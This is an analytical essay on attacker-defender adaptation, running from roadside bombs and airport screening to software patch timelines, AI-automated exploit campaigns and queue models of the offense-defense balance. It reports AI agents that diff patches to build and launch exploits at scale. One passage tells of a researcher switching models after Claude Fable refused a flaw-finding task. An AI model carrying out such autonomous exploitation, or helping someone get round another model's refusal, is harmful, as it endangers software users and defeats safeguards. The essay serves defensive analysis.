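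Bombers responded to jamming by changing frequencies, and the military then had to change the jammers. Bombers could also avoid radio altogether. Intersec (2014) describes bombs in Afghanistan that a hidden person set off through a wire and others that exploded when a victim stepped on a pressure plate, often made from metal saw blades. Troops used metal detectors to search for buried bombs. By 2012, according to Stars and Stripes, a typical Taliban bomb contained little or no metal, and its explosive was made from fertiliser or a chemical used in match factories.

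In September 2008 Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, director of the Pentagon's Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), told Congress that the agency normally needed four to 24 months to develop and deliver a countermeasure (Metz 2008, *On the Enduring Capabilities of a Counter-IED Organization*). Training could start much sooner. When bombers turned to homemade explosives, JIEDDO began a course on recognising them 22 days after identifying the gap in its training. Those 22 days don't include the time it took to notice the change, or the time before most soldiers had taken the course.

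Heavy equipment took longest. Mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below. A few bomb-disposal teams already used them, but the Pentagon took almost two years to act on requests to buy them for combat units. It asked manufacturers for proposals only in November 2006, and the trucks began to arrive in large numbers in 2007, four years after the bombing campaign in Iraq started.

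There is no equally good measurement of how long the bombers took to adapt. The House committee notes that JIEDDO began only in 2008 to compare the dates of its countermeasures with changes in the type of trigger. The bombers had the easier task, since they could swap a garage-door remote for a length of wire without a factory or a budget.

Drone warfare in Ukraine has gone through a similar cycle. Both armies jam the radio link between attack drones and their pilots. In 2024, Russian units began to fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands just as a wire carries a bomber's signal. Jamming doesn't affect these drones, so defenders have had to hang nets over roads or shoot the drones down.

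### What did the spending achieve?

The United States had spent nearly $14 billion on JIEDDO and its predecessors by late 2008. By 2012 the total for fighting roadside bombs had passed $65 billion, including $45 billion for armoured vehicles, according to Stars and Stripes.

Metz's main evidence of success was the fall in casualties per bomb. In June 2003 each bomb caused more than one casualty on average, and by 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine to cause one. The House committee was not convinced, because this ratio also improves when insurgents plant more bombs. For example, the ratio improves ninefold if insurgents plant 900 bombs instead of 100 and still kill or wound 100 people.

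In Iraq the number of bombs did fall. Metz said that monthly incidents fell from about 2,800 in late 2006 to about 500 some two years later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JIEDDO Winning “Strategic” IED Fight*. But all forms of violence in Iraq were falling by then. The House committee also mentions the new counterinsurgency strategy, Sunni tribes that had turned against the insurgents, stronger Iraqi forces and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr.

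In Afghanistan, where JIEDDO supplied much the same equipment, the number of bomb attacks rose from 3,014 in 2007 to 16,689 in 2011, so it is hard to credit the equipment with the decline in Iraq. The share of bombs that troops found before they exploded stayed at about 50% during JIEDDO's first five years, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The number of foreign soldiers killed per bomb in Afghanistan fell between 2010 and 2012. In 2010, more than 9,000 devices killed 368 coalition troops, or about one for every 25 devices. In 2012, bombs had killed 124 by early autumn, and JIEDDO expected more than 16,000 attacks that year. Even if deaths had reached 200 by December, that would be one for every 80 attacks. JIEDDO credited armour, training, detectors and intelligence. But the United States had also withdrawn 33,000 troops, and by 2011 most attacks were hitting Afghan forces and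 civilians, whose deaths this ratio doesn't count.

Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) reached a less favourable result in *Insurgent Learning*, using declassified records of individual explosions in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. Neither the detonation rate nor the casualty rate fell during those years. They think insurgents adapted quickly enough to neutralise the American investment, citing accounts of new devices and tactics.

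The money spent on new defences may have saved many lives even though the casualty rate stayed flat. If bombers were improving all the time, the rate would have risen without those defences. To find out whether the money was wasted, researchers would need to compare similar units with and without a given countermeasure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told lawmakers in 2009 that JIEDDO lacked reliable data for judging its own efforts, which left JIEDDO poorly placed to help with such comparisons.

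### Safer vehicles and total deaths

Economists made such a comparison for the armoured trucks, known as MRAPs. By 2012 the Pentagon had bought nearly 27,000 of them, and its deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, the army's standard light truck. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps scientist who had campaigned for MRAPs, gave a smaller figure in Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012), saying that for every four or five soldiers who died in armoured Humvees in Iraq, one died in MRAPs hit by similar bombs.

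Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, accept that the heavier trucks protect the people inside better. But they argue that deaths per attack are the wrong measure, because insurgents and soldiers both change their behavior once the trucks arrive.

Suppose insurgents plant 100 bombs against Humvees and 20 of them kill a soldier each. If the soldiers rode in trucks that were four times as safe, the same bombs would kill five. But if the insurgents then aimed half their bombs at foot patrols, where 30% of bombs kill a soldier, 2.5 soldiers would die in trucks and 15 on foot. Deaths would fall from 20 to 17.5, or by an eighth, even though the trucks are four times as safe as Humvees.

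To capture such effects, Rohlfs and Sullivan compared all deaths in each unit, on foot or in any vehicle, with the trucks the unit had that month. Their data covered about a fifth of US Army units in Iraq between 2004 and 2010. Replacing the lightest trucks with moderately armoured ones saved lives in infantry units, at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. Replacing the moderately armoured trucks with the heaviest ones did not appreciably reduce deaths. They also found strong evidence that armoured and cavalry units that received the heavy trucks drove them more and used their tanks and other heavily armed vehicles less.

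Gayl replied that insurgents needed larger charges to destroy the trucks, which used up their stocks faster, took longer to prepare and gave troops more chance of catching them. This benefit would be hard to see in the economists' comparison. They adjusted for everything that affected all units in the same province and month, so that a general fall in violence would not count in the trucks' favour. But if the trucks made insurgents plant fewer bombs across a whole province, units without the trucks would benefit too, and the adjustment would remove that benefit.

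Gayl's evidence has the opposite weakness, because deaths per attack leave out any bombs that insurgents aimed elsewhere. The large fall in army casualties also began before many of the heavy trucks had arrived, so the trucks can't have started it. Together, the two sides make a good case that the trucks saved many of the people inside them, but a much weaker case that they reduced total deaths by a similar proportion.

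### Metal detectors and other hostage-taking

American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, about five years after a wave of aircraft hijackings began in 1968.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) counted several kinds of international terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on the recent numbers of every kind. They included a term for each of six policies to estimate how much each count changed when the policy began. Modeling the attacks together let them see whether other kinds of attack rose, while a model of hijackings alone would have shown only whether hijackings fell.

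After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common. However, kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, became more common. Like the stadium guards in the two-target example, the detectors protected the places where they were installed but made other targets relatively more attractive.

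The method can't distinguish a policy's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In February 1973, weeks after universal screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and quarterly data can't separate the effects of the agreement from those of screening. Later reviewers still accept the main result. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports that detectors reduce hijackings but may shift attackers to other methods. That review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure, so the size of the shift is much less certain than its direction.

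An airport authority that counts only hijackings would wrongly call the detectors a complete success. Counting all attacks is better but can still mislead, because some kinds kill more people than others. Suppose screening prevents ten hijackings in which nobody would have died, and the attackers carry out three assassinations instead. There are seven fewer attacks but three more deaths. Sandler saw something similar when governments protected buildings better. Terrorists who attacked people instead may have caused fewer incidents but harmed more people, according to the US National Science Foundation's account of the research.

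## How long do defenders have between the discovery of a software flaw and its use?

The Pentagon never had a good measurement of how long Iraqi bombers took to adapt. Records are better for software, because developers date their patches and security firms log the first attacks they see. The table follows a flaw in an imaginary booking program for dentists. The flaw lets anyone who types a certain web address read patients' files.

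| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | A programmer makes the mistake, and the program ships with it |
| 2 March 2026 | A researcher discovers the flaw |
| 4 March | The researcher reports it to the developer |
| 1 June | The developer publishes a patch and a public warning |
| 3 June | A criminal has a working exploit, a method of attack that uses the flaw |
| 14 July | A practice in Leeds installs the patch |
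| Never | A practice in York installs it |

A practice that installed the patch on 2 June was never exposed to this criminal. In Leeds the exposure window lasted 41 days, and in York it will stay open until the practice replaces its computer. The response lag began in March, three months before any dentist could do anything about the flaw.

If the criminal had found the flaw in 2023, before the researcher did, it would have been a zero-day, and every practice would have been exposed for three years without knowing it.

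William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh described this kind of life cycle in *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000). They traced three flaws through the records of the CERT Coordination Center, which handled reports of computer break-ins, and found that intruders kept using flaws long after a fix was available. Break-ins became widespread once somebody had scripted the attack so that people with little skill could run it, whereas publicity alone did not have that effect.

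In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied the years before flaws are disclosed, using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits. An exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone first found its flaw. Outsiders rarely found the same flaws, discovering about 5.7% of those in a typical stockpile within a year. The exploits came from a single private source, so the figures may not hold for flaws that are easier to find. They also date from a time when people did most of the searching. If thousands of people now run similar AI models over the same code, they may find the same flaws more often.

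### Learning the flaw from the patch

Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so once a patch is published, defenders need to install it before attackers use the flaw. Microsoft (2026) writes in the summary of its latest annual security report that "a patch is also a disclosure". Suppose the dentists' update adds one line, which checks that a user has logged in before the program opens a file. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that line and infer that the old version skips the check.

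The developer can't send the patch only to honest customers, since a criminal can be a customer too. Holding the patch back would leave everyone exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw.

Security specialists call a flaw with a published patch an n-day, where n is the number of days since the flaw became public. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on n-days than to hunt for zero-days. With an n-day, the AI has only a limited amount of changed code to examine.

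Zero-days showed no sign of a surge through the end of 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company may have discovered it in time to prevent that.

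### How fast are attackers?

Published figures for the speed of attackers sound alike but measure different intervals. Two of the three figures in the next table come from Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. The third is the average time to exploit from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
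| Microsoft | Someone discovers the flaw "in the wild" | Someone has turned it into a weapon | Median under 24 hours |
| Microsoft | The flaw becomes public | Attackers use it | Under 10 days |
| Google | The developer releases a patch | Attackers use it | Average of minus 7 days |

The first figure is little help in estimating how long defenders have after a patch. An attacker could discover a flaw, write an exploit the same afternoon and keep it for a year before anyone else learned of the flaw.

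Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average time from a flaw's patch to its use by attackers was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative. A negative average means that use came before the patch on average, but fast patching can still protect against most of the flaws. Suppose attackers use eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it. The average is minus seven days, yet an organisation that always patches within four days escapes eight of the ten.

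These averages also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacks. Developers and researchers published nearly 40,000 flaws in the first half of 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added just over 110 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, most of them within a week of disclosure. That is roughly 0.3% of the number published, although the two periods differ slightly.

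CISA's catalogue misses some exploited flaws. The security company Recorded Future counted 161 in the first half of 2025, more than CISA listed for those months, according to Security Point Break (2026). Even several times as many would be a small share of all flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of damaging flaws. A threat model that expected an attack on every new flaw within a day would therefore greatly overstate the danger, but defenders have to guess which flaws will be in the 0.3%.

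### How fast are defenders?

The best recent data on patching come from Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Its 2026 edition covers how organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which they had most reason to fix. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Eclypsium, a company that secures network devices. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% alone (Blizine, 2026). A partial fix leaves some of an organisation's machines unpatched, and an attacker may need only one.

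The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 43-day figure probably understates how long defenders take. Organisations never completed the fix in about three-quarters of cases, so 43 days can't be the median for all cases and is presumably the median for completed fixes only. If so, organisations had fully fixed only 13% of these flaws by day 43.

Defenders may have been working at least as much as the year before, since they had 50% more flaws from the catalogue to patch, according to CPO Magazine (2026). An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 such flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. Counting every copy of every flaw, Security Point Break reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, while the total grew by 78% to 527 million.

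Patching therefore behaves more like the line for vaccine in Kaplan's smallpox model than like a fixed delay, so queue models such as Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues' *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) suit the problem. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the AI developments of 2026. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before falling.

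Organisations fix a larger share of flaws in some kinds of equipment. In the previous year's edition, they had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in edge devices, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home, according to SecurityWeek. That figure and the 26% cover different sets of flaws, so the difference between them doesn't show that patching halved.

A simple calculation puts the two clocks together. Suppose that organisations patch half of the remaining machines every 43 days, which is generous given the figures above. The share still unpatched after t days is then

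2^(−t/43)

If attackers need 63 days to produce an exploit, as in Google's 2018 average, 36% of machines are still vulnerable when they attack. That share rises to 92% if attackers need only five days.

Now suppose defenders return to their earlier pace and halve the number of unpatched machines every 32 days. On day 5, 90% of machines are still unpatched, hardly fewer than before. The improvement helps against attackers who work through their targets slowly, because the average machine is now exposed for 41 days after the exploit appears instead of 57, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who can reach every machine on the first day.

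At the other extreme, some machines are never updated. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 58% of Microsoft's detections for five leading flaws involved one that became public in 2020. This fits the pattern that Arbaugh and his colleagues described. Not every detection is a successful break-in, but attackers would be unlikely to keep trying a six-year-old flaw if it never worked.

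### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that many schools and offices use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 it issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media. The earliest victims therefore had no patch to install. Four days later, an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker began a much larger campaign. GreyNoise, which monitors attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed that campaign almost minute by minute.

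At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker downloaded PaperCut's warning and the software versions from before and after the patch. AI agents compared the two versions, developed exploits and tested them on a small imitation of an office network. At 18:39 they took over a real server in Australia. The next morning, the attacker launched hundreds of agents at once, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education.

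Defenders had four days to install the patch, and anyone who did so in that time escaped this campaign. People often quote just under four hours instead, but that is the time from when the attacker began work to the first break-in. Defenders were lucky to have four days. If the attacker had started when the patch came out and worked at the same pace, the mass attack would have begun within 18 hours. Riley reports that researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used AI to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure, so an earlier start was quite possible.

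There is good evidence that the attacker learned from the patch. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the same campaign, which the company found in a folder the attacker had left open to the internet. The files included comparisons of patched and unpatched versions.

The damage was smaller than the number of break-ins suggests, partly because the attacker didn't follow up every one. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, including an American high school where this happened within seven minutes. Ordinary defences also limited the damage. At one target, a firewall run by Cloudflare blocked the attack, although the PaperCut server behind it appeared to be vulnerable. One of the three routes to full control worked only where the victim had also failed to patch two flaws from 2021.

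GreyNoise credits AI with the speed and scale of the campaign. Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have taken without it, and skilled people were comparing patches long before AI could. The scale is harder to explain without AI. In Arbaugh's day, a script repeated the same steps against every target and stopped when something unexpected happened. These agents worked on many victims in parallel, and when their software developed a fault halfway through the campaign, they found and fixed it automatically.

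### A tool that reads every patch

The PaperCut attacker chose the target and at one point had to give the agents permission to continue. In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a tool, exploit_agent, that works without a person in that role. It was on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Riley, each time the developers of a popular web application announce a patch, the tool compares the code before and after. When it finds a likely flaw, it has AI models draft an exploit, then runs the exploit automatically.

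Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen attackers use any fully autonomous system of this kind. The same server held data stolen from victims, apparently with an emphasis on French media, entertainment and education websites. This suggests that the system was used in real attacks, but the server also held more ordinary break-in scripts, which may have collected some of the data.

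For a threat model, the important change is who gets attacked. A human attacker who has to spend days on each patch will choose flaws in widely used or valuable software. Once a program does the work, an obscure web application may also be worth attacking, so its users can no longer assume they will be left alone. Microsoft cautions that AI-directed attacks are still few and that people still direct most complex break-ins.

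### When a rumour is enough

Developers usually try to keep a flaw secret until they have a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds the flaw tells the developer privately, and the two agree on when to announce it. Keeping a flaw secret is harder for open-source projects, which publish their code and often discuss changes to it in public.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found in August 2026 that the usual week or two between discussing a fix and releasing it had become dangerous. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that about ten minutes after a fix appeared for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website received requests that tested for the same type of flaw. The timing could be a coincidence, because attackers probe the whole internet all the time, but ten minutes is suspiciously short. Microsoft found that a newly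 started container, a packaged program on a server, receives its first attempted exploit after a median of 5.3 hours.

Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he writes that he could have been using it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was a single flaw, and he already knew that it existed and could recognise the right answer. But watchTowr, a security company that studies new exploits, also writes that a comparison of code, the wording of a warning or a credible rumour is often enough to find a flaw.

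In October 2026, the reference numbers of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, leaked onto online forums before the patch was out. Willison (2026) later reported that exploits were circulating by the night before the release. When attacks can follow a leak this quickly, coordinated disclosure protects users only if each of the many developers and suppliers told about a flaw keeps it secret until the patch is released.

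Willison concludes that open-source projects need new procedures. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's article, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private and releasing software continuously, so that a fix reaches users soon after it becomes public. They also include virtual patching, in which a network company blocks an attack before it reaches unpatched machines, much as Cloudflare's firewall did in the PaperCut campaign. Small projects also want access to the strongest AI models, which Project Glasswing gives to selected defenders.

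Each proposal has a drawback. Developing a fix in private means fewer people check it before release. Continuous releases give users more updates to install when they already can't keep up. A network company can block only attacks that it recognises and that pass through its network.

AI is adding to the developers' workload. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 reports of flaws in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. He can't dismiss them, because about three-quarters contain something that needs attention. The reference numbers for these flaws used to arrive in two or three days and now take three or four weeks, so he publishes fixes without them. Attackers can read a fix the day it appears, while an organisation whose security software looks up flaws by number may not learn for weeks that it needs the update.

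## If AI speeds up both sides, who gains?

Attackers can also use the AI tools that flood Craig-Wood with bug reports. Suppose AI makes everyone who finds, patches or exploits software flaws four times as fast. Yun and colleagues examined this case with their queue model, in which a flaw stays open until someone patches or exploits it.

### Arrivals, patches and exploits

As long as the number of open flaws stays level, flaws leave the queue as fast as they enter it:

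arrivals = patches + exploits

In one example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, such as a week, and defenders can patch only 2.5, so attackers exploit the other 2.5. The next table compares this with two kinds of fourfold acceleration.

| What speeds up | Arrivals | Patches | Exploits (from the balance) | Exploits (in the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Arrivals, attacks and patches | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
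| Arrivals and attacks only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

The paper's own figures are lower and don't balance. In the bottom row, 20 flaws enter the queue each week and fewer than 16 leave, so the queue would grow forever, although the researchers describe it as steady. Idle defenders can't explain the gap, because fewer patches would leave more flaws for attackers. The researchers used a version of the model that advances in discrete time steps, which may lose some departures, but they don't explain the gap. The ratios differ less than the figures themselves. Exploits rise fourfold in the middle row on either calculation, and in the bottom row they rise 6.4-fold in the paper and sevenfold when arrivals and departures balance.

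When everything becomes four times as fast, attackers still exploit half of all flaws, but there are four times as many exploits each week. This is worse for the victims unless they also recover four times as fast. Yun and colleagues write in their introduction that exploits can grow more than proportionally even when both sides speed up equally. Their example doesn't support this, since exploits grow exactly in proportion.

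Under this balance, if attackers alone become four times as fast and 5 flaws still arrive each week, they still exploit only 2.5 a week. They reach each flaw sooner, so the number of open flaws falls from 100 to 25, but they can't exploit more flaws than defenders leave unpatched. This follows from the assumption that attackers eventually exploit every flaw that nobody patches. In reality they use well under 1% of published flaws, so faster attackers could do far more harm than in the model. The model's "exploits" are better understood as flaws that defenders fail to patch in time.

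The model is more useful for showing how much spare capacity defenders need. In another example, an average of 100 flaws arrive each week. If defenders can patch 100 a week, attackers still exploit about 7, because flaws arrive unevenly and a busy week leaves some unpatched. If defenders can patch 200, attackers exploit only 0.3.

### Flaws that wait a very long time

To compare the model with real software, Yun and colleagues used records of 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Fix times had a heavy tail, meaning very long delays were much more common than in a standard queue model.

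Suppose 1 flaw in 100 is still open after 100 days. If developers fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, 1 in 10,000 is still open after 200 days and 1 in 100 million after 400. If fix times have a heavy tail, 1 in 280 might still be open after 200 days and 1 in 800 after 400. The earlier calculation, in which organisations patch half the remaining machines every 43 days, also assumes a constant share, so it understates how many machines stay vulnerable for years if installation times have a heavy tail.

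The researchers also proved that with such a tail, a bad period affects the number of open flaws long afterwards. A company that measures its backlog for one quiet quarter may badly misjudge its usual risk.

They then tested whether defenders could do better with the same total effort. A learning program set the amount of patching according to how many flaws were open. In the simulation, this cut the average number of open flaws from 268 to 147. Volunteer maintainers can't shift their hours so freely, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The records also contain no attacks, so we can use them to test how the model represents patching but not exploitation.

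### Attackers who attract more attackers

In Yun's model a flaw disappears after one exploit, whereas the PaperCut flaws let attackers into hundreds of systems. Cosandal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Yun's paper, count how many times attackers exploit each flaw before defenders patch it. In their model, each active attacker attracts others, then exploits the flaw once and leaves. Attacker growth is the rate of attracting others minus the rate of exploiting and leaving.

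Defenders have two jobs, and either can hold them up. They have to discover the flaw, and then they have to patch it, which means working through a queue of other flaws. How fast they get through the queue depends on their spare patching rate, which is the number of flaws they can patch per unit of time minus the number of new ones. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

attacker growth < discovery rate, and attacker growth < spare patching rate

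Suppose the number of attackers doubles every week and the chance that a flaw is still open halves every week. About one flaw in a thousand is still open after ten weeks, but it has about a thousand times as many attackers as a new one. Each week adds as much to the average as the week before, so the average grows without limit. If the chance of survival falls faster than that, later weeks add less and less, and the average is finite.

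In the researchers' main example, attacker growth is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching rate is 0.20, which gives an expected 34 exploits per flaw. When they double the abilities of both sides, the expected number becomes infinite. They conclude that security can worsen even when both sides improve equally.

However, "equal" here covers only some of the rates. AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. The researchers keep the arrival of new flaws and each attacker's exploit rate fixed, in order to isolate the effect of the other changes. Their formula gives very different results for other choices:

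| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching rate | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attraction, discovery and patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
| The same, plus the exploit rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Doubling every rate leaves both conditions unchanged, because it only changes the unit of time. There are still 34 exploits per flaw, but twice as many flaws arrive, so exploits per week double, as they would in Yun's model.

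The infinite result depends on the questionable assumption that AI would help attackers find a flaw but not exploit it. The 6.6 is no more reliable. Exploits fall in that row because attackers who finish sooner have less time to attract others, but a real attacker who has broken into one company can use the same flaw against the next.

Defenders could also respond to the change by moving effort from patching to discovery. In the infinite case, they patch much faster than they need to but discover flaws too slowly. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching rate. If the defenders in this case shifted effort until both rates were 0.85, the formula would give 3.8 exploits per flaw instead of infinitely many. This assumes that effort moves between the two jobs without loss, which is optimistic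 when discovery requires security researchers and patching requires system administrators.

No flaw can produce infinitely many break-ins, since the number of computers is limited. The researchers also study a version in which attackers lose interest over time, and the expected number of break-ins is always finite in that version. The heavy tail that Yun and colleagues found is another reason not to take the threshold literally. Cosandal's model assumes that the chance of a flaw staying open falls by a constant share each week. With a heavy tail it falls more slowly, and the expected number would be infinite for any attacker growth, however small. Attacker growth must therefore slow at some point, and the result depends on how soon.

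### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, concentrates on what happens inside a company whose AI tools find more flaws than its staff can fix. The backlog starts to grow when AI speeds up discovery by more than a critical factor:

critical factor = flaws the team can fix per month / flaws it has to fix per month without AI

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 hidden flaws. The company's tools find 1% of them each month, or 10, and its programmers add 10 new ones, so the number of hidden flaws stays level. The team could fix 25 a month, which makes the critical factor 2.5. If AI then makes discovery ten times as fast, the tools find nearly 100 flaws in the first month. The backlog of found but unfixed flaws grows for about 18 months, until it reaches about 480. By then so few hidden flaws remain that discoveries fall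 below 25 a month, and the team clears the backlog about five years after the speedup.

In the long run, the speed of discovery doesn't matter, because the tools can find only the 10 flaws that programmers add each month. Faghani also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting flow. If AI-written code raised the number of new flaws from 10 to 30 a month, the team would never catch up.

The backlog can grow without the danger growing. In this example the total number of flaws, hidden and known, falls by 15 a month from the start, because the team now fixes 25 a month instead of 10. After 18 months there are 730 flaws instead of 1,000. The company is still more exposed in Faghani's model, because only known, unfixed flaws add to the risk. Treating hidden flaws as harmless is reasonable if attackers run similar tools and find the same flaws at about the same time, but it is wrong for a zero-day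 that only an attacker has found.

Overload can also leave dangerous flaws waiting behind trivial ones when reports arrive faster than staff can assess them. A simple count doesn't capture this loss of quality, but Faghani's model includes it.

Faghani also simulated networks of 260 connected systems in which flaws were discovered eight times as fast as normal, and compared two remedies. One was doubling the number of flaws that staff could fix. The other was segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder can't easily move between machines. The paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can work better in networks with a few central machines, but in its results for such a network, doubled fixing led to a lower risk score (0.66) than segmentation did (0.83). Using both gave 0.62. Every input was invented, so these results don't show how a real company would fare.

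### Running out of flaws

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this balance can change just because both sides invest more, whereas military writers have often treated it as a fixed property of an era's weapons.

In their model of zero-days, a program has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

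A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, none are left. Equal growth therefore helps attackers until both sides have found half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a long border that large ones can cover.

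The advantage shifts to defenders only if they can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship under missile attack, because interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 20 against 20 produce 4. Yun's symmetric example has the same proportional growth, because defenders never run out of flaws to patch when new ones arrive four times as fast.

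The model also counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that defenders fix only a share p of what they find. If each side finds a share f of the 100 flaws, the attacker can use

100 × f × (1 − p × f)

If defenders fix every flaw they find (p = 1), the number of flaws attackers can use peaks at 25, as before. If defenders fix half or fewer (p ≤ 0.5), that number keeps rising until both sides have found all 100 flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. If defenders fixed the same share of what they found, attackers could still use 74 of the 100 flaws after both sides had found them all. Better discovery would then favour defenders only if they also got better at installing fixes.

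Defenders benefit when both sides discover the same flaws. If attacker and defender each find 50 flaws, the attacker has 25 zero-days when half of the flaws are the same and none when all of them are. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than human researchers do, which would help defenders even in the short run. Ablon and Bogart's data on rediscovery are too old to settle the question for AI.

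### Which tasks does AI speed up?

The models take the size of each speed-up as given. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) looks at where speed-ups are likely. It collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in computer security and nine that attackers do, and considers how AI would affect each.

A fourfold improvement in AI might not make patching four times as fast, because installing a patch usually takes longer than writing it. Organisations have to check that an update won't break anything, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024, when it grounded flights. They may also need approval to restart machines or buy new tools. Attackers can tolerate more mistakes and need fewer approvals. Lohn therefore expects AI that tests updates to help defenders more than AI that writes them.

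Attackers also have limits. They can't copy files faster than the network allows, and they often work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. An intruder who runs a large AI model on a victim's machines, or sends data out to one elsewhere, risks detection, while the victim can run the best model it can afford. Defenders can also slow certain actions, for example by requiring a person's approval before anyone encrypts a whole disk.

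The number of attempts may matter more than their speed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in. With 400 attempts, the chance is 98%, and defenders would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.25% to bring it back to 63%. But Lohn points out that more attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker and shut down the machines behind the attack.

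Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. That is fair for a question this broad, but Lohn lists the arguments without weighing them against each other, and data already support some of them. Verizon's figures show that patching was falling behind in 2025, before the AI campaigns of 2026. That puts the world closer to the bottom row of Yun's example than to the middle row, and attackers gain for as long as that continues.

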